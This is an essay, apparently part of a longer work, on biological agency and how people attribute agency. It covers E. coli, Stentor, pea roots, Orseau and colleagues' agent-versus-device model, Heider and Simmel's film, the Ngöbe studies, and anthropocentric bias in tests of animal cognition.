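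DiFrisco and Gawne (2025), in *Biological agency*, criticise biologists and philosophers who claim that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain agency. In their view, natural selection has produced complicated feedback mechanisms that explain everything agency was supposed to explain. They also find no evidence that thinking in terms of agency could lead to better experiments.

This is a strong objection to anyone who thinks an organism has agency only if mechanisms can't fully explain its behaviour. It is weaker against those who think mechanisms produce agency. Water really freezes, even though freezing is only what its molecules do. Selection and agency may also explain different things. Selection among its ancestors explains why *E. coli* has a chemical memory at all, but a particular cell has just extended its run because of what happened around it in the last four seconds.

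Still, selection can account for things that look like achievements of the individual. When *E. coli* enters a warm gut, the temperature rises before the oxygen runs low. The bacteria respond to the warmth by turning down genes they use for living with oxygen, while oxygen is still present. An observer might well say that the cells expect the change. Ilias Tagkopoulos, Yir-Chung Liu and Saeed Tavazoie reported in 2008 that this response largely disappeared after they grew the bacteria for many generations in conditions where oxygen rose after the temperature did. Selection had produced the apparent expectation over generations, without any single cell needing to learn it.

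Hugh Desmond, one of the two philosophers who asked whether agency is a fiction, has proposed a model that leaves agency something to explain. He bases it on deliberation, in which people settle on one of several options. To describe this without mentioning thought, he says that an organism breaks a symmetry in the environment in which selection acts. For example, selection might favour peahens that mate with showy males without determining which of two equally showy males a particular peahen picks. Desmond applies the idea to bacteria finding food as well as to animals choosing mates.

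This starts from the human case and removes the features that a bacterium could not share, but it may remove too much. A pencil balanced on its tip also breaks a symmetry when it falls, but it does not deliberate in any sense. When *E. coli* tumbles in a uniform liquid, chance seems to settle its new direction in much the same way. Symmetry breaking counts as something like deliberation only if the outcome depends on the organism in a way that the pencil's fall does not depend on the pencil. A bacterium that extends a run because its memory registers an improvement meets that requirement better, but one option is already better than the other, so it is less obvious that there is a symmetry to break.

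### A cell that tries something else

Some single cells have more than two behaviours. *Stentor roeselii* is a trumpet-shaped cell, large enough to see without a microscope, that attaches itself to pond algae. It draws in food by beating the tiny hairs, or cilia, around its mouth. In the early 1900s the American zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings squirted irritating red powder at it. He reported that it bent away, then reversed the beat of its cilia, then contracted, and finally let go and swam off.

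In 1967 two psychologists, Reynierse and Walsh, reported that they could not reproduce Jennings's observations. They could not obtain *S. roeselii*, so they used *S. coeruleus*, which prefers swimming to staying put and swam away as soon as they disturbed it. They were behaviourists, who emphasised the effects of the environment on behaviour. In *A Complex Hierarchy of Avoidance Behaviors in a Single-Cell Eukaryote*, Dexter, Prabakaran and Gunawardena (2019) suggest that one species may therefore have seemed as good as another. For decades, experts on these cells dismissed Jennings's observations because of this experiment on the wrong species. Jeremy Gunawardena came across the story about forty years later and, according to Scientific American, spent years suggesting a repeat of Jennings's experiment at laboratory meetings before he found collaborators.

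They obtained the right species from a pond on an English golf course. The red powder rarely had any effect, so they used tiny plastic beads in a solution that contained a toxic preservative, sodium azide. They released pulses of this mixture near each cell through a fine glass needle and filmed what happened. The cells varied a great deal, and few of them went through the whole sequence, but there was a clear tendency:

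- All 44 cells that detached had contracted first.
- Thirty of those 44 had also bent or altered the beat of their cilia at some point before detaching.
- Among 44 cells that contracted and also bent or altered their beat, 40 contracted later.

If the order were random, we would expect contraction to come later in about 22 of the 44 cells, with a standard deviation of about 3.3. The observed 40 is more than five standard deviations above that. The figure of 30 is weaker evidence. Dexter and colleagues compare it with a baseline in which each cell has a 50% chance of bending or altering its beat at some point, and it is hard to say why 50% should be the right baseline.

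They then looked at how many contractions each cell made before it let go. The proportion of cells still attached after k contractions was close to e^(−0.689k). If a cell has the same probability p of detaching after every contraction, that proportion should be (1 − p)^k, so:

p = 1 − e^(−0.689) ≈ 0.50

The cells behaved as if each of them tossed a fair coin after every contraction.

Dexter and colleagues describe the sequence as a form of decision-making, in which the cell "changes its mind" about how to respond. They also say that Jennings's experiments were evidence for agency, which they equate with cells' capacity to make decisions. Marshall's commentary on the experiment, *Cellular Cognition* (2019), compares the cell with a traffic light. An electronic circuit can step through a series of states in order if each part stays in its current state until something switches it. A protein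 could work the same way by gaining and losing a phosphate group. Nobody has yet found the molecules that do this in *Stentor*.

Marshall thinks the essence of decision-making is choosing among several behaviours and changing the choice after experience. The experiment gives good evidence that the cells choose, but much less that experience changes their choice. Jennings had also claimed that cells learn to skip the early responses when the irritation recurs. Dexter and colleagues did not test this, but Marshall found six cases in their published data in which a cell began one of two rounds of irritation by reversing its cilia and the other by contracting. The reversal came in the first round in five of these cases, which fits Jennings's claim, but six cases are very few.

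The coin toss is slight evidence against learning. If a cell were learning that contraction does not help, we would expect it to be more likely to leave after its fifth contraction than after its first, and it was not. The coin toss is also a problem for accounts that make choice central to agency. The cell can apparently go either way in the same circumstances, as Steward requires, and it breaks a symmetry, as Desmond requires. But if a random chemical event determines which way the cell goes, it is hard to see the result as something the cell controls.

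Dexter and colleagues considered whether they had unintentionally prompted the sequence, as questioners had prompted Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic. They thought this implausible, partly because in one case two cells responded differently to the same pulse. A more serious difficulty is that the preservative might have built up around the cells. If a small dose makes *Stentor* bend and a large dose makes it contract, then a growing dose would make it bend first and contract later, even if it kept no record of what had already failed. Dexter and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether the cells were reacting to the arrival of a pulse, to its length or to the accumulated preservative.

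### Pea roots and risk

Plants do most things by growing, so their behaviour is easy to miss. Hagai Shemesh, an ecologist at Tel-Hai College in Israel, told The Wire that people have tended to under-appreciate plants' ability to behave. In 2016 he, Efrat Dener and Alex Kacelnik of Oxford University published an experiment on whether pea plants respond to risk.

The researchers grew each pea plant with its roots divided between two pots. Oxford University's *Not so pea-brained after all! Pea plants demonstrate ability to 'gamble'* reports that in a first test the plants grew more roots in the richer pot. The researchers then gave both pots the same average concentration of nutrients, but kept the concentration constant in one and let it vary in the other. The plants grew more roots in the variable pot when the average was below 0.01 grams per litre, and more in the constant pot when it was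 0.15 grams per litre or higher.

The team had predicted this from a theory about how animals and people should take risks. Ashley P. Taylor writes in The Scientist that most people take risks only when the safe option would not give them what they need. Suppose a stranded traveller needs $900 to get home and is offered either $800 for certain or a coin toss that pays $1,000 for heads and nothing for tails. The toss is worth only $500 on average, but he should take it, because $800 will not get him home. Likewise, a plant that would starve on the average supply has little to lose by favouring the variable pot, while a plant that is doing well should favour the constant one.

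Kacelnik said the findings led the team to model the plants' decisions as they would an intelligent agent's. This looks like a counterexample to DiFrisco and Gawne, since thinking of a plant as an agent suggested an experiment that few botanists would otherwise have tried. They could reply that the idea for the experiment came entirely from reasoning about what natural selection should favour, as in Okasha's example of the bird and its eggs.

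The result can also be explained without any sensitivity to risk. In an invented example, a root grows by 0, 1, 4, 7 or 8 grams a month when it receives 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 units of nutrient. In poor conditions, a root in a steady pot gets one unit each month and grows by one gram, while a root in a variable pot alternates between zero and two units and grows by two grams on average. In rich conditions, the steady root gets three units and grows by seven grams, while the variable root alternates between two and four units and averages six. The plant therefore grows more root in the variable pot when nutrients are scarce and in the steady pot when they are plentiful, without detecting the variation.

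Dener, Kacelnik and Shemesh themselves pointed out that uneven responses to nitrogen, in each root and in the plant as a whole, might account for some of their results, even if plants never evolved a way of dealing with variability. They added that some animals' attitude to risk may likewise be a by-product of how they perceive and learn. So it would be unfair to use this explanation against peas alone.

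An earlier experiment, *The Effects of Nutrient Dynamics on Root Patch Choice* (2010), tested whether roots respond to changes in nutrient supply. It used 360 pea plants, each with its two roots in separate pots. A pot received a steady 0.025, 0.125 or 0.225 grams of nutrients per litre, or a supply that rose or fell between the lowest and highest of these levels. Each of the 15 possible pairings had 24 plants. *Understanding interdisciplinary perspectives of plant intelligence*, which surveyed opinions about such cases, describes peas that grew more roots where nutrients were scarcer but increasing than where they were more plentiful but constant. One could say that these plants anticipated a better future, or that their roots respond to an increase, much as *E. coli* does, and that in nature a supply that has been increasing often keeps increasing.

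Critics of plant cognition think that researchers adopt the first way of talking too readily. In 2007 a group of plant scientists led by Amedeo Alpi objected to the name "plant neurobiology", arguing that plants have no neurons, synapses or brains. That objection counts against claims that plants have nervous systems, but it rules out cognition only if cognition needs neurons, which is one of the points in dispute.

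A failed replication is more damaging. In 2016 Monica Gagliano and colleagues reported that pea seedlings could learn to associate a breeze from a fan with light, and later grew towards the side where the fan predicted light would appear. Kasey Markel repeated the experiment in 2020 with more plants, analysed the results without knowing how each plant had been trained, and found no sign that the seedlings had learned the association.

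Researchers can also use psychological terms before the evidence supports them. *When two become one* (2025) describes how peas grow towards a support as "perceptual completion", a term from psychology for seeing a partly hidden object as a whole. But it leaves open whether the roots or the parts above ground touch the support first. Until this is known, it is hard to know how much there is for the plant to complete.

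Most of these criticisms concern learning, perception or thought. Fulda could accept all of them and still regard the pea as an agent, because he does not think agents need any of these abilities. Kacelnik also said that the team did not consider plants intelligent in the way animals are. A critic who wanted to show that the divided roots are not evidence of even Fulda's simpler kind of agency would have to argue that each root merely grows as its own pot allows, and that the plant does not distribute its growth.

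### Ten moves towards a light

Evidence for a goal can look much stronger than it is, as an invented example shows. Suppose that a small creature in a dish makes ten moves, all towards a light. We compare three models of its behaviour. In the goal model, it is trying to reach the light and will get round obstacles if it can. In the reflex model, it turns towards whichever side is brighter and goes forward. In the chance model, it moves at random.

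| Model | Probability that a move is towards the light | Probability of a detour when something blocks the path |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Reflex | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Chance | 0.5 | not used |

If the moves are independent, the probability of all ten is 0.9^10, or about 0.349, on the goal model and 0.5^10, or about 0.00098, on the chance model. The ten moves are therefore about 357 times as probable on the goal model as on the chance model. But their probability on the reflex model is also 0.349, so they are not evidence for the goal model over the reflex model, and another thousand moves of the same kind would not change that. It would be a mistake to report the ratio of 357 as overwhelming evidence that the creature wants to reach the light.

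Now suppose we put a barrier in the creature's way five times, and each time it pushes against the barrier instead of going round. The probability of this is 0.2^5, or 0.00032, under the goal model and 0.9^5, or about 0.59, under the reflex model. The five trials therefore favour the reflex model by about 1,845 to 1. If the creature had gone round every time, they would have favoured the goal model by 8^5, or 32,768, to 1.

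These figures also show that a prejudice either way could keep someone wrong for years if they only watched. Someone who starts out thinking the goal is a thousand times more likely than the reflex will still think so after watching the ten moves. After the five failures, she should think the reflex is nearly twice as likely as the goal. Someone with the opposite prejudice, perhaps because he takes Morgan's canon to mean that we should always prefer the simpler explanation, would need to see detours before he changed his mind.

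### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, developed a general method for such comparisons. They describe a "device" by a rule that says what it does in response to each input, and an "agent" by what it is trying to achieve. The method takes a large set of possible devices and a set of possible agents, gives each one a starting weight, and works out how probable each set makes the observed behaviour. If we start with even odds, the result is:

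P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

M_g is the probability of the behaviour according to the weighted mixture of agents, and M_d is its probability according to the mixture of devices.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The devices could respond only to what was directly in front of them and to their own last move. This gave 24 possible situations with four possible moves in each, so there were 4^24, or about 280 trillion, possible rules. Each agent was trying to reach one of the balloons but sometimes made a mistake. The odds below follow from the probabilities they report.

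| What the triangle did | Better explanation | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Went round in circles for 25 steps | Device | More than 200 million to 1 |
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Reached a hard-to-reach balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would have been enough | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The clumsy route was better evidence of a goal than the direct one. Although it was longer, it led to a place that was hard to reach, and a simple rule is unlikely to get there by accident. The random path shows a weakness of the method. Neither explanation fitted that path well, but the method considers only those two, so it still gave the device a probability of 92 per cent.

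In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for a different one. When each agent could have only one goal, the comparison strongly favoured describing the triangle as a device. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals, it favoured describing the triangle as an agent by an even larger margin, although the movements were the same. A human-centred bias could enter such a calculation even if it doesn't refer to humans, because an observer who lists only the goals that would occur to a person may mistake a creature with some other goal for a device.

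The method does reduce another kind of unfairness, which is that a determined sceptic can invent a reflex to explain the result of any experiment. In the most general version, Orseau and colleagues assign a starting weight of 2^(−ℓ) to a device whose description is ℓ bits long. A reflex that takes ten more bits to describe than its rival must therefore give the observed behaviour 1,024 times the probability to end up with equal weight. They mention the network that proposes moves in the Go-playing program AlphaGo. It can play well by reacting to the current position, without searching ahead, but it is much easier to describe it as trying to win than to list its millions of numerical parameters.

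However, a high score does not show that the moving object has a goal of its own. The experimenter could make the triangle follow any path, so when it went straight to a balloon, the only goal may have been the experimenter's. Orseau and colleagues present their result as a subjective probability, which depends on what the observer knows, not as a discovery about what is inside the system. Barandiaran and colleagues would say that this probability leaves out whether the system has a norm of its own. Still, the method is a clear improvement on intuition for judging which description predicts better.

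### Blocked paths in real cells

Real cells show that even a detour can mislead an observer. *Paramecium*, a single-celled swimmer common in ponds, backs away from an obstacle and swims off in a new direction, which *Integrative Neuroscience of Paramecium* describes as trial and error. *An electrophysiological and kinematic model of Paramecium* reproduces the retreat with a simple loop. Touching the object lets an electric current into the cell. When the current grows large enough, it triggers a signal that makes the cell swim backwards until it no longer touches the object. This is still a reflex, but it would do much better in the barrier test than the reflex in the invented example.

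Some behaviour can be explained without even a reflex. *Biomechanics of Tetrahymena escaping from a dead end* describes how another single-celled swimmer escaped from the narrowing gap between two plates. Some cells swam backwards, turned and went forwards again. Others turned away without reversing, and the researchers classified these escapes as hydrodynamic, meaning that the flow of water around the cell could account for them. An observer who saw only that the cells kept getting out might conclude that they all had a way of avoiding dead ends.

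To decide between the remaining models, we need another disturbance for which they make different predictions. If a barrier has a short way round and a long one, a creature that backs off and turns at random should take each about as often, while one that is heading for the light should learn to prefer the short way. *Paramecium* may do more than back off and turn, since *Attempts to retreat from a dead-ended long capillary by backward swimming* notes that single cells often try a different behaviour when one has failed. Experiments can settle whether they do this, but calling them agents because of it depends on the definition of agency.

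In 1969 Julius Adler showed that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that it cannot use as food, because they fit the same receptors as chemicals that it can use. This counts against the idea that the cell detects nourishment as such, but not against the idea that it is an agent. People also enjoy artificial sweeteners, and we still regard putting one in coffee as an action.

Observers can therefore attribute too little to an organism or too much. Reynierse and Walsh's experiment led people to deny a real sequence of responses in *Stentor*, and Gagliano's led some people to credit peas with a kind of learning that a larger experiment did not find. Further experiments could settle much of what remains unclear about both organisms. If researchers changed the nutrients in one of a pea plant's pots and the root in the other pot grew differently, the plant would be coordinating its roots, not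 just growing each one according to local conditions. If they rinsed away the preservative between identical pulses and a *Stentor* cell still bent first and contracted later, the cause would have to be a change in the cell and not a build-up of preservative around it.

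## How people attribute agency, and whether the human model is universal

Biologists can compare several models of what a root or a cell is doing and design an experiment to choose between them. But most of the time, people see something move and get an impression of whether it is acting with a purpose. Psychologists have studied these impressions since at least the 1940s and have often found that people describe the moving thing as if it were a person. But they have mostly studied people in Western countries, so it is unclear whether everyone judges this way.

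### Two triangles and a disc

In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed 34 undergraduate women a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move in and around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They showed it twice and asked the women only to write down what happened. One woman described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, though she called the large triangle "he" at one point. The other 33 described the shapes as living beings, nearly always people, though two saw birds. Nineteen told a connected story. In a typical one, a man has arranged to meet a woman, she turns up with another man, and the two men fight.

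The stories depended on what the film showed. Heider and Simmel told another 36 women to treat the shapes as people and then questioned them about the film. All but one described the large triangle in words such as "aggressive", "mean" or "bully", and 33 said the disc went into the house for protection or to get away from the fight. When a further 44 women saw the film backwards, all but two still described human actions, but their stories varied much more. One was about a prisoner and his executioner, another about parents arguing over a child.

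Presumably none of the women believed that a piece of cardboard was angry. They may have talked about people because that was the easiest way to describe the film. Heider and Simmel's own summary also says the triangles "fight", and they explained that a purely geometrical description would be too complicated. This fits Dennett's view that we attribute goals when doing so is the most efficient way to keep track of what something does. The experiment is therefore good evidence of which descriptions people use, but weaker evidence of what they think is really an agent.

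### Moving at a human pace

Morewedge, Preston and Wegner (2007), in *Timescale Bias in the Attribution of Mind*, tested whether people see more mind in things that move at about the speed of a human being. In their first study, 240 people rated humans and various animals, plants and rocks by marking two lines, each 115 millimetres long. One line was for how fast the thing moves and the other for how far it appears to have a mind. The researchers then calculated:

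distance from human pace = |speed rating of the thing − speed rating of humans|

The greater this distance, the less mind people saw, with average correlations ranging from −0.44 to −0.63 across three samples. On average, humans scored 68 for speed and 108 for mind, a Venus flytrap 40 and 32, and a sunflower 23 and 11. People have other reasons to deny that a sunflower has a mind, but the pattern also held among animals with brains. The weight of an animal's brain did not predict how much mind people saw in it.

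Three experiments then varied the speed itself. Students watched films of robots, moving shapes and toy figures, including a plastic Godzilla, at a slow, medium or fast speed. Others watched people walking along a city street at 0.67, 1.35 or 2.03 metres per second. In both of these experiments, viewers attributed the most mind to whatever moved at the middle speed.

In the last experiment, 94 students watched a cartoon of a purple blob oozing down a street and eating a stop sign, a car and a bicycle. The blob moved the same way in every version, but the people in the background moved at its pace, at a third of that speed, or 3.3 times as fast. The students rated the blob highest for consciousness, intelligence, thought and intention when the people moved at its pace. The effect was small and only borderline significant. If the effect is real, trouble following what slow and fast things do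 is not the only reason they seem mindless, because the blob was equally easy to follow in every version.

This bias could easily keep us from noticing what plants do. The pea plants that grew more roots in one pot than another took weeks to do so, and nobody standing beside them would have seen anything happen. Morewedge and colleagues suggest that a plant in a time-lapse film might seem to want the light it grows towards, although the film changes only the speed. At the other extreme, a computer program may try and reject thousands of options before we notice that it has started, so we see only the result. Morewedge and colleagues think the bias may have evolved because it is useful to guess the intentions of creatures that we could catch, escape from or imitate. Even if it helped us survive, the bias gives us no reason to think that slow things lack goals.

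*Timescale Halo* (Hernandez, Preston and Hepler, 2014), co-written by one of the three researchers, later raised a doubt about this explanation. It suggests that people may simply feel more positive about those who move at an average speed. This could well explain the results for the walkers, because that experiment combined ratings of mind with ratings of competence and intelligence. It is a less natural explanation for the blob, because people would have to feel more positive about a car-eating blob when it moves at the same speed as the crowd.

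### Ngöbe and American judgements

Many psychologists think that people everywhere have the same basic idea of a mind, which properly applies to humans and other animals. When members of an Indigenous community say that the sun thinks, these psychologists conclude that they are stretching the idea to cover something it does not fit. ojalehto, Medin and García (2015), in *Agency concepts across cultures*, proposed that some communities may instead have a different idea of what an agent is. (bethany ojalehto writes the name in lower case.)

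They tested this with the Ngöbe, an Indigenous people of Panama to which García belongs. The community they worked with has about 600 members, who live by farming, fishing and diving on a forested Caribbean island. The researchers interviewed 11 Ngöbe adults and 11 undergraduates at Northwestern University, near Chicago. *Grounding principles for inferring agency* (2017) reports this comparison again, along with a larger experiment on 24 Ngöbe adults and 35 students.

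In the smaller experiment, each participant received 16 photographs of people, animals, plants, natural things such as the sun and the ocean, a robot and a computer. Participants ranked the pictures by how much of a given capacity each thing had, and set aside anything they thought lacked it altogether. Each person did this for about three of five capacities: thought, communication, morality, hunger and desire. In the larger experiment, the researchers used 14 pictures, including one of a tote bag, and asked about communication, memory, morality, fear, pain and hunger. The table shows how often, on average, participants said that each kind of thing had each capacity.

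| Kind of thing | Ngöbe (11 people) | US (11 people) | Ngöbe (24 people) | US (35 people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 93% | 85% | 95% | 99% |
| Animals | 100% | 83% | 98% | 98% |
| Plants | 55% | 21% | 70% | 39% |
| Sun, ocean, rocks and similar | 45% | 8% | 31% | 4% |
| Robot and computer | 38% | 29% | 15% | 24% |
| Tote bag | not included | not included | 7% | 0% |

The Ngöbe participants did not credit everything with more capacities than the students did. In the larger experiment they credited the robot and the computer with fewer, though this difference was borderline. It was clearer for communication, memory and morality taken alone. The students attributed these to the robot and the computer 40% of the time and to things like the sun and the ocean 7% of the time. The Ngöbe participants attributed them to the robot and the computer 17% of the time and to things like the sun and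 the ocean 36% of the time.

The groups also gave different kinds of reasons. In the smaller experiment, the researchers counted how often certain themes came up per hundred words of explanation. The students compared things with humans, or otherwise took a human point of view, 2.7 times, against 0.8 for the Ngöbe participants. The students also mentioned consciousness, or the lack of it, more often (1.3 times against 0.2). The Ngöbe participants referred more often to relationships with other beings or the surroundings (7.5 times against 3.8) and to needs, purposes and changes of state (4.3 against 0.9).

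Many Ngöbe participants thought barking was enough evidence that a dog can communicate, whereas students often wanted to know whether the dog meant to convey a message. One student said cows have "primal instinct" rather than higher levels of thought. A Ngöbe participant said plants are hungry "for the rain that falls".

ojalehto and colleagues conclude that the students treated agency as a mainly human capacity that requires consciousness, while the Ngöbe participants treated it as a capacity for directed interaction. This fits most of what people said, though not all of it. The researchers had also expected the students to talk more about brains and other inner parts, and they did not. They also wrote the list of themes with this contrast in mind, so other themes might have shown more common ground.

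In the larger experiment, ojalehto and colleagues tried to strengthen their case by varying the questions. They asked half the participants whether something could feel hunger, for example, and the other half whether it could feel hunger for food or nutrients. The longer questions, which mention a relationship, raised the proportion of things that Ngöbe participants included from 46% to 60%, but made no reliable difference to the students' answers. Ngöbe participants may think of agency in terms of relationships. But asking what a thing is hungry for may also have suggested to them that it is hungry, a possibility that ojalehto and colleagues discuss. The second explanation is more plausible because the longer questions also led Ngöbe participants to credit a tote bag with more capacities. However, Ngöbe participants credited plants and natural things with more capacities than the students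 did even when the questions were short, so the wording does not explain the main result.

### What two groups can show

Evidence from two groups can be enough to refute a claim about everyone. If most people in one community attribute memory or communication more readily to the ocean than to a robot, then not everyone judges these capacities by how closely a thing resembles a human.

But we cannot generalise from these two groups to how Indigenous and Western people think. In the larger experiment, the students were 19 years old on average and taking a psychology course, while the Ngöbe participants were 37 on average and had spent fewer than five years at school. The Ngöbe participants also knew far more about plants and probably less about robots. Any of these differences might explain some of the results. Language probably does not, because 11 of the students did the interview in Spanish,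 as the Ngöbe participants did, and answered much like the other students.

The groups were also less uniform than their averages suggest. A statistical method that sorted people by their rankings, without using where they came from, put 31 of the 35 students and eight of the 22 Ngöbe participants in one cluster. The other 14 Ngöbe participants were in another. The eight in the students' cluster were less likely to live by farming and fishing, and less likely to have Ngöbere as their main language. A model with a single shared ranking also fitted the data, because nearly everyone put humans and other animals near the top.

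One could still object that Ngöbe participants share the students' idea of agency and just know more about what plants do. The doctoral thesis *Who's at Stake?* (ojalehto, 2017) takes up this objection and describes further experiments that asked people to predict how plants would behave. The two groups' ideas about agency guided their predictions, which suggests that the groups differ in more than how they talk about agency. However, greater knowledge of plants would also lead to different predictions, so the experiments do not fully answer the objection.

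The questions are a further problem because they came from an existing survey about minds. Saying that the ocean remembers doesn't settle whether it acts, and hunger and pain are not actions. So a study meant to avoid the human model still measured agency with a list of capacities that people would think of first in themselves. A later review, *Do (We Think That) Plants Have Agency?*, confirms that people's views on whether plants are agents differ a good deal across cultures and languages. It adds that nobody yet knows whether universal biases shape these judgements.

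### One template, two errors

People see a cardboard triangle as a bully, yet they overlook a plant responding to its surroundings. It is odd that we miss agents when we are so quick to see them.

The philosopher Mike Dacey suggests a way to resolve this in *Anthropomorphism as Cognitive Bias*, which treats anthropomorphism as a way of thinking that may lead to true or false beliefs. In his view, we automatically interpret animals' behaviour with the habits we use for people. He gives the example of a 1961 photograph of Ham, a chimpanzee on his way to the capsule that would take him into space. Ham seems to be grinning with excitement or pride, but chimpanzees make this face when they are afraid. Someone who thinks Ham is happy has read his face as if it were human, but has not overestimated his intelligence, since happiness takes no more intelligence than fear.

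Dacey writes about animals and says little about overlooked agency, but we can extend his account. If we recognise agents by comparing things with a human template, we will see an agent where something matches the template on the surface, as the triangles do, and miss one where nothing matches, as with roots. Anthropomorphic and anthropocentric bias would both result from the same habit.

If this is right, people's judgements should depend on how human a thing seems, regardless of what it can do. Some of the evidence fits this well. Urquiza-Haas and Kotrschal (2015) cite several studies in which people attributed more human mental states to animals that looked and behaved more like humans. The purple blob example fits too, because the only thing that changed was the blob's speed relative to the people around it.

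There is much less evidence that the template makes people miss real agents. The blob, the toys and probably the robots had no minds, so people who gave them low ratings when they moved slowly were closer to the truth. Only the walkers certainly had minds, and a general liking for people who walk at a normal speed may explain that result. We may not need the template to explain why people overlook plants either, because if we cannot see a root move, we have no movement to compare with a human's.

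To tell these explanations apart, researchers could show people a time-lapse film of a climbing plant at several speeds, all fast enough to make the movement visible, and ask whether the plant is trying to reach its support. If people said yes most often when it moved at about human pace, that would favour the template. If they said yes about equally often at every speed, the explanation would be that plants normally move too slowly for us to see them moving.

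The Ngöbe results fit the template least well. A robot resembles a person more than the ocean does, but Ngöbe participants mostly attributed more agency to the ocean. The template was supposed to predict what people count as an agent from its resemblance to humans, and it no longer does that if we say the Ngöbe have learned to apply it more widely. It seems more likely that the template describes how the American students judged. Everyone may still share the automatic habit that Dacey describes, because ojalehto and colleagues studied which capacities people infer, not how they detect agents. Ngöbe viewers might also see a bully in Heider and Simmel's film.

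Dacey also thinks the usual remedy is a poor one. This is Morgan's canon, which tells researchers to prefer the simplest psychological explanation of an animal's behaviour. It corrects only for overestimating intelligence, so it would not have helped anyone with Ham. It may not work even when people do overestimate intelligence. In a study of racial bias, people told to avoid using race made more biased errors than people given no such instruction. In another study, people became less biased when they planned to think the word "safe" whenever they saw a Black face. Dacey concludes that specific information that goes against the bias is more useful than general warnings, and suggests that researchers use a checklist of rival explanations.

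He accepts that someone needs to test whether this would work for judgements about animals. Writing down the rivals is good practice in any case, but a checklist does more to prevent false attributions than to reveal agents we have missed, because nobody fills one in about a plant unless it has occurred to them that the plant might be doing something.

### From judgements to the concept

People's judgements about agency do not establish what agency is. In the larger experiment, 88% of Ngöbe participants said that the sun is alive, but this does not show that the sun has goals, and we have no reason to think that it would find another way round if something blocked its path. The researchers' category of needs, purposes and changes of state is much broader than goal-directed behaviour, and it included remarks about rain falling. American students often look for consciousness, but this does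 not show that agency requires it.

The studies bear on the argument that clear cases fix the meaning of "agent". Both groups credited humans with nearly every capacity, which supports the claim that any account of agency must include humans. But in the larger experiment both groups included other animals 98% of the time, so humans were not the only clear cases. The groups also agreed about many cases while disagreeing about why they counted. A student and a Ngöbe participant might both say that a dog communicates, the student because the dog seems to mean something by its bark and the Ngöbe participant because it barks.

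The claim that all people understand agency through conscious human action is therefore probably false. A defender of the human model could reply that the Ngöbe participants have a different concept, and that philosophers are only trying to explain their own. This is reasonable, but it means accepting that people can think about agency without taking humans as the model. The defender then has to say what the human model is useful for, and it may well be more useful in law than in botany.

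## What human-based tests have missed in animals

Comparative psychologists, who compare the minds of different species, have taken many of their questions from human psychology. They ask whether elephants have sudden insights, or whether apes understand what others know, because people do both. The answers matter for agency because an animal that finds a new way to reach food, or gets someone else to fetch it, is more likely to be acting on purpose than one that only repeats a routine. But elephants and chimpanzees have failed such tests and then done better when researchers changed the test.

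### Three ways of favouring humans

The philosopher Cameron Buckner, in *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum* (2013), distinguishes three forms of anthropocentrism. In the methodological form, researchers test animals on things that humans do well, or borrow tasks from human psychology, without considering what the animal is good at and how it lives. In the evaluative form, we find animals intelligent or interesting only if they behave like us. In the semantic form, we take a term such as "memory", which is vague in the way "bald" is, and make it precise by deciding that only the human level of ability counts.

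Evaluative anthropocentrism can determine which animals researchers study. *The Anthropocentric Bias in Animal Cognition* (Scotto, 2024) describes a long-standing assumption that only the "most intelligent" animals were worth studying, because the aim was to explain how human thinking evolved.

Buckner is most worried about semantic anthropocentrism combined with human vanity. People give careful reasons for things they did on a whim, remember events that never happened, and are overconfident in their own abilities. If we define an ability by what humans do, and overestimate how well they do it, we will demand something of animals that people rarely manage. Buckner calls this "anthropofabulation", from "anthropocentrism" and "confabulation" (making things up without realising it).

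Memory is one of his examples. Some sceptics say that animals cannot remember past events in the way we do unless they consciously replay them. Psychologists often test for this in people by asking whether they "remember" something or merely "know" it. But patients who confabulate report remembering things that never happened, and ordinary human memory involves a lot of reconstruction. Sceptics may therefore be judging animals by a standard that people meet less often than they think.

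The primatologist Frans de Waal coined a related term, "anthropodenial", for refusing to recognise human-like qualities in animals that have them. It describes a wrong conclusion about an animal, whereas anthropofabulation is a mistake about the standard used to judge animals.

### An elephant and a plastic cube

In the early twentieth century, the German psychologist Wolfgang Köhler hung bananas out of reach of chimpanzees, and some suddenly fetched boxes or sticks to reach them. Köhler took this as a sign of insight because the chimpanzees had not found the solution by trial and error. Elephants have large brains and use tools in other ways, but they had done badly on such problems.

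In *Insightful Problem Solving in an Asian Elephant* (2011), Foerder, Galloway and colleagues began with the usual kind of test. At the National Zoo in Washington, they put fruit beyond the bars of an indoor enclosure and gave three elephants bamboo sticks. The elephants used the sticks to scratch themselves and hit the floor and walls, but never to reach for the fruit.

The researchers then moved outdoors and hung a branch baited with fruit from a cable, too high for the elephants to reach with their trunks. They again left sticks in the yard and added something to stand on. Kandula, a seven-year-old male, had a sturdy plastic cube 61 centimetres high that he already knew as a toy. The two females, aged 33 and 61, had a metal tub of the same height. Keepers had trained all three to stand on the tub, but nobody had trained them to move an object and climb on it to get food.

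Kandula never used the sticks to get the food, and for six sessions of about 20 minutes he did nothing useful with the cube either. In the seventh, he rolled it under the branch, put his front feet on it and pulled the branch down. The next day he used the cube nine times, once to reach blossoms on an overhanging tree. He later fetched it from about 21 metres away, and from a passage where it was out of sight when he entered the yard. When the researchers replaced the cube with a tractor tyre, he stood on that in three of four sessions. When they provided chopping boards and assorted toys instead, he tried several things and ended up balancing on a large ball.

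Foerder and colleagues think that earlier experimenters had treated the trunk as if it were a primate's hand. An elephant finds food by smelling and touching it with the tip of its trunk, but to hold a stick it has to curl the tip back, which interferes with both senses. An elephant using a stick to reach an apple may therefore struggle to locate it, whereas a person doing the same can still see the apple.

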